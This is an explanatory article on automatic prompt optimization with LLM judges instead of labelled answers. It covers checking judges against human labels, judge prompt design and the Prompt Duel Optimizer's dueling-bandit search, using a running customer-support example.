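# Using LLM judges to optimize prompts without ground-truth labels, and checking the judges against humans

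## Optimizing a prompt when there are no correct answers to score against

Automatic prompt optimization uses a program to search for the instructions, or prompt, with which a language model does a task best. The program, called the prompt optimizer, writes new versions of the prompt and selects among them. The model that follows the prompt is called the task model. Developers use prompt optimizers because language models are sensitive to wording and finding good wording by hand takes a lot of trial and error.

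A company that wants a language model to draft replies to its customers might start with the prompt "You are a support agent for an online shop. Answer the customer's message politely and briefly." The company's software puts each incoming message under this prompt and sends both to the task model, which returns a draft. If some drafts promise refunds that the shop doesn't give, a developer can add a line about refunds, read ten more drafts, find another fault, and keep going like this for a week. A prompt optimizer automates this process. The company has thousands of old customer messages to try prompts on, but no correct reply to any of them.

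### The loop, and what it uses labels for

Most prompt optimizers repeat four steps:

1. Propose: a language model writes new candidate prompts, usually by revising earlier ones.
2. Run: the task model carries out the task under each candidate, on a sample of inputs.
3. Score: the optimizer turns the outputs into one number per candidate.
4. Keep: the optimizer retains the best candidates and starts again from them.

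An early version of this, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), treated the instruction as a program and searched a pool of model-written candidates for the one that scored highest on a chosen function. Its prompts matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another. The method doesn't specify the score function, which in practice has mostly been accuracy. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* that most optimizers assume a supply of labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with correct answers.

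*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical labelled loop. The researchers split 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples evenly into a training set and a validation set. They ran the current prompt on the training set, then gave the prompt and the examples it got wrong to a language model and asked it to analyse the errors and write revised prompts. They scored the revisions on the validation set and kept the most accurate, repeating the process for at most three rounds. The loop therefore needed labels both to find the failures and to choose between revisions. The final score came from a separate test set. This matters because a prompt that scores best on one sample has usually done so partly by luck, which makes its score on that sample too high.

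Support replies fit this scheme badly because a message about a late parcel, for example, has many good answers. The company could pay staff to write a reference reply to each message, but it would still need a way to compare drafts with those replies. The traditional measures count shared words, so they mark down a good draft that uses different ones. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) note in *G-EVAL* that such measures track human ratings poorly, especially on open-ended text. Even tasks with clear answers can lack labels when a team needs them. Wu and colleagues mention industrial text classification, where a team wants a decent prompt at launch, before anyone has built a large labelled dataset.

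### A language model in place of the answer key

The common substitute for correct answers is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare the task model's outputs. These judges come in two basic forms.

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a customer message, a draft reply and some criteria, such as whether the draft answers the question and promises nothing outside shop policy, and returns a grade or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one message and two drafts, written under two different prompts, and picks the better draft. In *UPA* (2026), a prompt optimizer that works without labels, the judge chooses from five verdicts, ranging from A being much better to B being much better, with a tie in the middle. The judge prompt also includes the line "Do NOT blindly favor the first response" to counter one of several known biases of judge models.

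Either form yields a score for a whole prompt by averaging over unlabelled inputs. With pass/fail verdicts and *n* customer messages,

score of a prompt = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

where vᵢ is 1 if the judge passes the draft for message *i* and 0 if it fails it. A prompt whose drafts pass on 170 of 200 messages scores 0.85. With pairwise verdicts the average is a win rate, the share of messages on which the judge prefers this prompt's draft to a rival's.

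A win rate is measured against other prompts, so the number of judgments grows quickly with the number of candidates. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, and each pair must be judged on many messages. Wu and colleagues still choose pairwise comparison because, they argue, it usually gives a more reliable signal than direct grades, which are prone to calibration problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that grading answers one at a time scales better but can miss small differences between two answers, and that the grades may shift when the judge model changes.

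With a judge in the scoring step, the company can use its thousands of old messages, and the loop runs as before. But the optimizer now maximizes a proxy score, the judge's average verdict, while the company wants true quality, meaning replies that its own staff and customers would call good.

Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, when they used it to compare chatbots. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. People quote these figures, but agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and the people and 63% among the people when the count includes ties and verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped places. Random choice would give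 33%.

Liu and colleagues studied pointwise grades in the same year. Their method, G-Eval, gave GPT-4 a task description and criteria, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then collected grades, such as 1 to 5 for a summary's coherence. On news summaries, the grades had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.165 for a standard word-overlap measure. But GPT-4 graded summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by professional writers, even when human readers preferred the writers' summaries. Liu and colleagues warned that using such grades as a reward to improve models could reinforce the models' own tendencies. A prompt optimizer also uses grades as a reward, but it changes the prompt rather than the model.

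### Checking the judge on 100 outputs

The company cannot label every draft that an optimizer produces, but its staff can label a hundred. A sample of outputs with verdicts from both humans and the judge is a calibration set; Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call the human-labelled sample a "golden set". Suppose the company's looks like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
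|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans pass** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Humans fail** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Humans and the judge give the same verdict on 75 + 10 = 85 drafts, so raw agreement is 85%. But they would often agree even if the judge ignored the drafts' content, because both pass most drafts. If the judge assigned its 85 passes at random, both would pass a draft with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so chance agreement is 71%.

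Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge fills:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the same figures, 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48, for judges on the MT-Bench questions of Zheng and colleagues, where judges choose between two answers instead of passing or failing each one. A judge that passed every draft would agree with the humans on 80 of the 100, only five fewer than the real one, but its kappa would be zero because its chance agreement is also 80%.

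Kappa still mixes two kinds of error that matter differently to the company. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 75/80 ≈ 0.94. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 10/20 = 0.50. This judge lets through half of the bad drafts, including, perhaps, half of the invented refunds. Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 ≈ 0.44.

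It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as the judge that passes everything.

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges identically. They object to raw agreement and kappa mainly because both depend on the mix of good and bad outputs in the sample. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule, and one judge caught 76% of the violations while another caught 57%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless outputs, but the first had a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49.

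This complaint has some merit for prompt optimization, which is meant to change the mix of good and bad drafts. Suppose a new prompt makes 95 of every 100 drafts good, and the judge keeps the error rates above. Raw agreement rises to 92% and kappa falls to 0.33, while J stays at 0.44. Someone could wrongly conclude from the agreement that the judge had improved, or from kappa that it had got worse.

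A hundred labels also give only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy on bad replies. The specificity of 0.50 is based on just 20 bad drafts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.70. The estimate for good replies is more precise because it is based on the other 80 drafts.

### Agreeing on outputs and ranking prompts

All of these measures test whether the judge agrees with people about single outputs. But an optimizer needs the judge to give the better of two prompts the higher score, and a judge can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

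The arithmetic is simple for pass/fail verdicts. If a share *x* of a prompt's drafts is truly good, then the judge's average verdict, as Collot and colleagues derive it, is

measured pass rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

The difference between two prompts' scores equals the true difference multiplied by J. With the judge from the table, a prompt with 80% good drafts scores 85%, and one with 90% good drafts scores about 89.4%, so a real gain of ten points shows up as 4.4. The order is still right, but the company needs more messages to tell the smaller gap from noise. In a related result, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that behaves consistently is enough to recover a ranking from two-level scores, but not from scores with three or more levels.

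This comparison assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rate under both prompts, which may not hold. Suppose the optimizer finds a prompt that produces warm, confident drafts which often misstate the returns policy, and the judge passes 80% of the bad drafts instead of 50%. If only 70% of this prompt's drafts are good, it still scores about 90%. That beats the original prompt's 85%, even though the share of good drafts is ten points lower.

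*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge with few errors will misrank systems if those errors all favour one of them, and that a mediocre judge can rank systems well if its errors fall evenly across them. The study had 48 judges (language models under various judging instructions, plus models trained specifically to score answers) rate the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. It measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The best judge reached 0.83, and the judges that did best on single outputs were not always the best at ranking systems.

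In a more recent study, averaging over many outputs largely cancelled the errors of some judges but not of others. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Every judge agreed poorly with the human votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Two judges, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the systems almost as the voters did (tau 0.89, or 2 of 36 pairs in the wrong order), but the judge with a kappa of 0.05 reached a tau of only 0.17, with 15 pairs in the wrong order. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The voters must account for some of the low agreement, since each comparison has only one user's vote. Nine systems are also too few to say much about why one judge ranks better than another.

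Those studies rank different models. Candidate prompts for one task model probably differ by less, which makes them harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models widened. If the same holds for prompts, a judge is least reliable late in a search, when the weak prompts are gone and the remaining ones perform similarly.

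For each of several reasoning tasks with known answers, Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts of varying accuracy and ran their optimizer twice, once with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and once with an "oracle" that always picked the more accurate prompt. With the oracle, the optimizer found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama, it reached the second-best prompt on one task, but on a geometry task its leading prompt ranked between sixth and eighth in accuracy for the whole run.

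## What a judge is asked to return, and which design choices matter

The same language model can be used to build many different judges. A judge may return a letter, a grade or a list of verdicts, and its prompt may contain criteria, examples or a request for reasons. Published judges usually differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing two of them doesn't show which choice made one better. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, varied the choices systematically and searched 4,480 judges for those that agreed best with people at a given cost.

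### A search over 4,480 judges

All of the judges did pairwise comparison. The search covered seven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and the option of judging each pair in both orders and averaging. It combined these with 80 prompts, which asked for the verdict in one of five formats:

- a letter for the better answer
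- a step on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better"
- a score from 0 to 10 for each answer
- a single number between 0 (A is better) and 1 (B is better)
- scores on five criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, which the software averages

The prompts also differed in whether they asked for the judge's own answer to the question, asked for an explanation, included a worked example, and required JSON, a structured format that software can read.

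Salinas and colleagues measured how often a judge and the human voter made the same choice (first answer, second answer or tie) on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They treated this agreement and cost as separate goals. A judge entered the top group if no other judge was at least as good on both and better on at least one. They then removed that group and repeated the process on the remaining judges until all were ranked. A cheap judge with middling agreement can therefore still rank well, while a judge that costs more and agrees less than a rival ranks below it.

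They used the ranking to drop weak judges early:

| Round | Judges | Comparisons per judge | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 1,792,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,440,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 1,419,200 |

Running every judge on all 3,548 comparisons would have taken 3.4 times as many judgments. The first round's 400 comparisons leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on a judge's agreement, but that round only has to pick out the best quarter or so. The best judges from the last round were then tested on 3,000 new comparisons. A prompt optimizer can also save calls by dropping the worst candidates after a few dozen messages.

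The search cost about $2,100. Evaluating the same number of judges with the method of Alpaca-Eval, a popular benchmark, would have cost about $2 million. Most of this thousandfold saving comes from using cheaper models. Each judgment costs about 3 cents in the Alpaca-Eval estimate and about a twentieth of a cent with the open-weight models, a factor of 64. Using fewer comparisons per judge saves another factor of 4.5, and early dropping saves a factor of 3.4.

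The search found judges with higher agreement and lower cost than earlier ones. With a default prompt, agreement rose with model size, from 36% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 50% for one with 72 billion, and models below 7 billion did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. But judges built on the same model also differed widely, and no obvious pattern separated good configurations from bad ones, which supports running a search but gives little guidance to a team that can't afford one.

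The judge that wins this search may not be the best at ranking prompts, because Salinas and colleagues selected judges by their agreement with humans on single comparisons rather than on rankings. They chose the former because it is steadier. With 6,500 judgments, it separated the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges (48% and 50%), while the judges' rank correlations with human ratings of whole systems (0.90 and 0.88) were too noisy to tell them apart.

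*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) isolates some of these choices on newer models. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and checked answers to hard exam questions against the correct ones. The choice of model mattered most overall, but no model was consistently best. For example, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. So a team that picks its judge model with one prompt and then rewrites the prompt may end up with the wrong model.

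### Pass/fail, scales and rubrics

LLM judges agree with people more closely on yes/no verdicts than on grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports with 2,593 criteria, compared yes/no verdicts with a three-level version that allowed partial credit. Agreement, measured by macro F1, which gives each verdict category equal weight, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels. Some of that gap arises because two raters match more often by chance when they have fewer options.

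No numeric scale is clearly best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three and found that judges' scores were usually closest to people's on the 0–5 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly smaller errors from 0–1 and 0–100 than from 1–7. Their clearest result was that judges overrated toxicity on a scale centred on zero (−3 to 3), probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

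Another drawback of coarse verdicts is that they often tie. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science questions with a judge's verdicts as the reward, once with true/false verdicts on each criterion and once with grades from 0 to 10. The grades led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger judge. Yet that judge's grades on the medical and science answers were less accurate than its true/false verdicts, measured against the majority view of three larger models. The grades seem to have helped because they produced fewer ties. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences among several answers to one question, so it learns nothing when they tie. Finer grades probably help a prompt optimizer less, because it averages over many messages.

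A rubric, or list of separate criteria, offers a compromise. The judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item, and the software adds them up. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe,

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where zᵢ is 1 if the output meets item *i* and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's weight. Negative weights are possible for faults. For support replies, the company might give accuracy about shop policy a weight of 3, completeness 2 and politeness 1. A complete and polite draft that invents a refund then scores 3/6 = 0.5, while an accurate and complete but curt one scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83. If the company thinks an invented refund should sink a draft whatever its other merits, it can set the score to zero whenever the accuracy item fails.

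Judges often agree with humans on single items. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fairly small open model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 yes/no items, with a kappa of 0.76. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, which may have inflated the agreement. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports exact agreement with psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items scored 0 to 2. In the most common disagreement, a judge gave full credit where a person gave half.

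Judges can also be stricter than humans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges confirmed 89–98% of the failures that human experts found in research plans, but accepted only 22–49% of the items that the experts had passed. The likely cause is again partial fulfilment, which the judges treated more harshly than the experts did. If a rubric doesn't specify how to treat half-met criteria, the judge model has to decide.

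A judge can assess each item in a separate call or the whole list in one call. Zhang and colleagues found that using one call for the whole list reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on items early and in the middle of the list, while the larger one changed much less.

### Criteria and worked examples

Explicit criteria take little work to write, and they matter most when there is no reference answer. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5 and removed parts of its prompt. With criteria and a reference answer, its grades correlated with human grades at 0.67. The correlation was 0.64 without the reference answer and 0.49 without either. Describing only grades 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing every grade.

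Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added one sentence of criteria to a generic judge prompt. GPT-5.4's accuracy at giving the best of four answers the highest grade rose from 71.7% to 74.7%, mostly because of gains on mathematics and safety questions. Adding a graded example instead raised accuracy by one or two points. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as one from the same category, so the example probably showed the judge how to use the scale rather than what a good answer looks like.

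More detail in a judge's prompt doesn't always help. In the exam-checking task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that long prompts hardly changed accuracy but made judges stricter, with wrongly accepted answers falling from 81% of all errors to 52%. They based their standard of correctness partly on the judges' own consensus. Rewording criteria without human labels can also create false confidence. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarified rubrics with five judges on three datasets and found that the judges agreed more with one another but not more with people.

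### Repeated grades and panels

A judge can give the same draft a 3 on one call and a 4 on the next. G-Eval, the 2023 method of Liu and colleagues, used this uncertainty instead of hiding it. It weighted each possible grade by the probability that the model assigned to it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5.

If the judge gives 60% probability to a grade of 3 and 40% to a 4, the weighted average is 3.4, which separates this draft from one that the judge would almost always grade 3. GPT-4 didn't expose these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 grades.

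Averaging repeated grades is a simpler version of this idea. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the mean of five sampled grades tracked human grades better than one grade at the most deterministic setting (0.67 against 0.64). The median and the majority grade gained less, since they usually return a whole number, such as 3 when the mean is 3.4. Lail and Markham raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% by averaging eight grades, and the first three grades brought most of the gain. But they counted every tie as an error, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties.

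When the judge returns a verdict instead of a grade, asking it repeatedly adds little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes over repeated pairwise verdicts from one small model. Accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

For an optimizer with plenty of unlabelled messages, new messages are usually a better use of money than repeated grades. Suppose that drafts' average grades vary by B across messages, and repeated grades of one draft vary by W (both measured as variances). With *n* messages and *k* grades each, the variance of a prompt's average score is

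(B + W/k) / n.

For a fixed number of judge calls *n* × *k*, this is smallest when *k* is 1. Repeated grading is more worthwhile when messages are scarce or when the task model's drafts cost much more than the judge's grades.

Panels of different models have a better chance of cancelling errors. In 2024 Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. But different models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, with 100 human labels per item as the standard. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is

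effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.39 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/φ ≈ 2.6. The best single judge matched the panel on that dataset and beat it on two others, by 84.2% to 77.7% in one case.

Rubrics don't stop judges from making the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when a specialised decision model got an item on a health benchmark wrong, three LLM judges repeated its error in 56% of their verdicts, compared with 28% expected from independent judges.

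Even so, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three judges reduced their deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. The results are compatible because a panel tends to beat its typical member but often not its best one. Identifying the best judge takes human labels, so a panel mainly protects teams with few or no labels from relying on a poor judge.

### What an optimizer needs from its judge

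An optimizer needs more judgments per prompt than a one-off comparison of a good system and a bad one, because the prompts it compares are similar in quality. Suppose one prompt produces 80% good drafts and another 90%. If the two samples are independent, the judge from the calibration table needs about 460 messages per prompt before the gap reaches twice its standard error. A perfect judge would need about 100.

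Judging 20 candidates on 200 messages takes 4,000 calls, which would cost about $2 at the average price in the search by Salinas and colleagues, or about $120 at 3 cents per call. Scoring three rubric items in separate calls would triple this. Small models can be good enough. Lail and Markham recorded their highest accuracy, 85.8%, with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models in their study, using a sentence of criteria and eight grades per answer.

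Without labelled errors, the optimizer also depends on the judge's written criticism to determine what to change. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on single answers. A judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote advice, and the model revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. Turning criticism of many answers into one better prompt is harder, because advice that improves one answer can make another worse.

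The judge must stay the same for the whole search. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models could change the share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers by up to 56 percentage points, with little change in accuracy. If the judge changes between rounds, a new prompt may win only because the new judge is more lenient. Developers should keep the exact model version, the judge prompt and the code that reads its output fixed, and rescore the current best prompt if any of these changes. Lail and Markham caution that a hosting service can also replace a deployment without notice, so it is worth regrading a few old drafts occasionally.

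### A judge prompt for support replies

The company's judge prompt could look like this, with its software filling in the parts in braces:

```
1. Check a draft reply written for an online shop's customers.
2. Shop policy: {policy}
3. Customer's message: {message}
4. Draft reply: {draft}
5. Answer each question yes or no. If the draft meets a
   requirement only in part, answer no.
6. accurate: Does the policy support every promise and every
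   statement about the shop in the draft?
7. complete: Does the draft deal with everything the customer asked?
8. polite: Is the draft polite throughout?
9. Example: "We will refund you today" fails "accurate" if the
   policy allows refunds only after the item comes back.
10. Return JSON with the fields accurate, complete, polite and
    feedback. In feedback, name the worst fault in one sentence
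    and quote the words at fault, or write "none".
```

Line 1 states the task but omits the prompt that produced the draft, so the judge gets only what a customer would see. Line 2 partly makes up for the missing reference reply, since a judge without the refund policy can't detect an invented refund. Lines 3 and 4 supply one message and one draft. A pairwise version would add a second draft here.

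Line 5 requires yes/no verdicts because people can check them easily. It also sets a rule for half-met cases, on which judges and experts disagreed, and staff who label drafts should follow the same rule. Lines 6 to 8 keep the criteria separate so that a friendly tone can't hide a false promise, and the software applies the weights of 3, 2 and 1. The judge checks all three criteria in one call to save money, but a small judge model may need a separate call for each. Brevity isn't one of the criteria because software can count words more reliably than a judge.

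Line 9 shows a failure that a judge might otherwise pass because it sounds helpful. Line 10 makes the output readable by software and gives the optimizer something to act on, and the quotation lets staff check a complaint quickly. Many judge prompts ask for reasons first, but this one puts the verdicts before the feedback because Zhang and colleagues generally got their best models with that order, particularly with their weaker judge.

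Before running the optimizer, the company can test the judge prompt on ten invented drafts, five clearly good and five clearly bad. Salinas and colleagues tested each of their 80 prompts similarly, on an obviously good answer and an obviously bad one. A judge that fails has a broken prompt or a parsing error. The check is easy to pass, so it doesn't replace the calibration set.

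## Choosing prompts by pairwise duels: the Prompt Duel Optimizer

The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) reduces the number of judgments needed by repeatedly choosing the comparisons that seem most useful for finding the best prompt. It used 750 judgments per run in its main experiments on reasoning tasks, whereas comparing every pair of 20 prompts on 200 messages would take 38,000. Wu and colleagues released PDO in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Two simpler methods, GLaPE and SPO, had already optimized prompts without labels.

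### Consistent answers and surviving prompts

*GLaPE* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) measures a prompt's self-consistency instead of using a judge. A model answers each question ten times with the same prompt, and self-consistency is the share of those answers that match the most common one. This share tends to be higher when the answer is right. On a set of school maths problems, it averaged 82% for correct answers and 49% for incorrect ones.

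But a prompt can also lead the model to the same wrong answer repeatedly, so GLaPE picks scores that stay close both to each prompt's self-consistency and to the scores of other prompts that gave the same answer. In one example, two prompts lead to the correct answer, 31, and three lead to 36. One of those three is 70% consistent, but the other two are only 40% and 30% consistent, so GLaPE cuts the first one's score from 70 to 50. The two correct prompts end up at 88 and 82.

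On eight reasoning datasets, the resulting prompts came within two percentage points of those from OPRO, an optimizer that scores prompts on labelled examples. GLaPE works badly when the model is consistently wrong. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones (91% and 95%), and GLaPE's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with accuracy. GLaPE also needs answers that can match exactly. Ten drafts of a support reply will all be worded differently, so the company would first need a way to decide which drafts say the same thing.

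*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (SPO; Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing outputs. It starts with a simple prompt and three questions without answers. In each round, a language model reads the current best prompt and its outputs and writes a revision. The task model answers the three questions under the revision, and a judge compares the new set of outputs with the old one four times, in random order. SPO keeps the winning prompt and permanently discards the other.

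A round takes eight model calls, and ten rounds cost about 15 cents per dataset. SPO's prompts averaged 66.9 across five benchmarks. OPRO, the best of five optimizers that used labels, averaged 66.6 and cost $4.51. On the one task where Xiang and colleagues varied the number of questions per round, performance rose at first as they added questions, then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the judge had to read too much at once.

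Three questions are very few for a decision that SPO never revisits. Suppose one prompt gives the better reply on 60% of customer messages. Even with a perfect judge, it wins at least two of three messages only 65% of the time, so SPO would throw away the better prompt in about a third of such contests. Asking the judge four times doesn't help, because all four verdicts concern the same three messages. Xiang and colleagues also argue that the judge's biases don't affect the overall direction of the search, since a verdict is only a reference for the next round. This seems too optimistic, because the verdict also determines which prompt survives.

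### The win matrix

PDO keeps a pool of prompts and remembers every result. In each duel, the task model answers one message under two prompts and the judge picks the better output. PDO stores the number of wins for each prompt against each other prompt in a win matrix. Suppose the company has three prompts and has run 20 duels for each pair:

| Wins of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
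| **A** | – | 12 | 11 |
| **B** | 8 | – | 11 |
| **C** | 9 | 9 | – |

A prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time is a Condorcet winner. Here that seems to be A. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because preferences can go in a circle. That would happen here if C beat A, since A beats B and B beats C. PDO therefore ranks prompts by their Copeland score, the number of opponents a prompt beats more than half the time. Here A scores 2, B 1 and C 0. There is always a Copeland winner, meaning a prompt with the highest score, though several prompts may tie.

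Copeland scores don't reflect the size of a win. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) gives an extreme case in which one option beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while a second option loses to it by that margin but beats all the rest every time. The first option has the highest Copeland score, but many people would choose the second. PDO uses average win rates only to break ties in Copeland scores.

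A's lead in the table is also weaker than it looks. If every win rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the duels, A's true win rate against B follows a Beta(13, 9) distribution after 12 wins and 8 losses. About 81% of that distribution lies above one half, so there is a 19% chance that B is better. For A against C, with 11 wins and 9 losses, the chance that A is better is only 67%. PDO treats the pairs as independent, so the chance that A beats both is 0.81 × 0.67 ≈ 0.54. There is also a 22% chance that the three prompts form a circle, with none beating both of the others.

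### Which duel to run next

Researchers call this kind of search a dueling bandit problem. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine: a gambler has to find the best machine while spending as little as possible on bad ones. In the dueling version, the gambler only learns which of two machines did better. PDO uses an algorithm by Wu and Liu called Double Thompson Sampling, with small changes. Each round has four steps:

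1. Drop hopeless prompts. For each pair, PDO computes a range around the observed win rate, extending √(1.2 × ln *t* / *N*) in both directions, where *t* is the number of the round and *N* is the number of duels between the two prompts. It then gives every prompt the benefit of the doubt, counts how many opponents each could beat at the top of its ranges, and keeps the prompts with the highest count.
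2. Choose a prompt. PDO draws a random win rate for each pair from the pair's Beta distribution and takes the remaining prompt that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. Choose its opponent. PDO draws new win rates and takes the prompt with the highest drawn chance of beating the one from step 2, ignoring prompts that it already clearly beats.
4. Run the duels on a batch of messages and update the matrix.

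If the 60 duels in the table took three rounds, the ranges in round 4 extend 0.29 in each direction. A's win rate against B could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.89, so all three prompts remain candidates. Suppose the first draw gives A a 0.63 chance of beating B and a 0.55 chance of beating C. A is favored over both, so it enters the duel. If the second draw gives B a 0.41 chance of beating A and C a 0.52 chance, C becomes the opponent, even though B is ahead of C in the matrix.

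The random draws stop the algorithm from settling on a prompt too early. A prompt with few duels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another chance. After many losses, its distribution is narrow and low, and the algorithm rarely picks it. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, Wu and colleagues compared Double Thompson Sampling with choosing pairs at random. After 15 rounds, its leading prompt scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale, depending on the type of question. Another algorithm based on random draws did almost equally well, so the details of Double Thompson Sampling probably matter less than the general approach.

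Wu and Liu prove that the algorithm makes fewer bad choices on average as the duels continue. The proof assumes a fixed set of options, stable preferences, no effect of presentation order and no exact ties between options. PDO changes its set of prompts during a run and usually stops after 30 rounds, so the theorem is only a limited guarantee for a real search. The algorithm also converges on the prompt the judge prefers, which may not be the best one.

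Treating pairs as independent also wastes some information. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C, but PDO learns nothing about that pair until the two meet. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, instead estimate one quality score θ for each candidate and assume that

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Twenty candidates then require 20 estimates, one per candidate, instead of 190, one per pair. This assumes that preferences never form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Karlekar and colleagues used this approach to improve answers to individual maths and programming questions, so it isn't clear how much it would help with prompts.

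### New prompts from the leader

Duels can only find the best prompt already in the pool, so PDO also adds new ones. After rounds 10 and 20, it removes the ten prompts with the lowest Copeland scores and has a language model write ten variants of the top three. A variant might change the tone, reword an instruction or add invented examples. On one logic task, a prompt with two worked examples scored 100%, while one that only described the method scored 85%.

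Wu and colleagues tested this mutation step on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and reported significant gains on eight, with the largest at about six percentage points. Testing 16 tasks separately is likely to make some gains look significant by chance, and only two remain significant after a standard correction for this. The results overall still lean towards mutation, since accuracy rose on 12 tasks and fell by less than one point on the other four.

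### Better prompts, often by small margins

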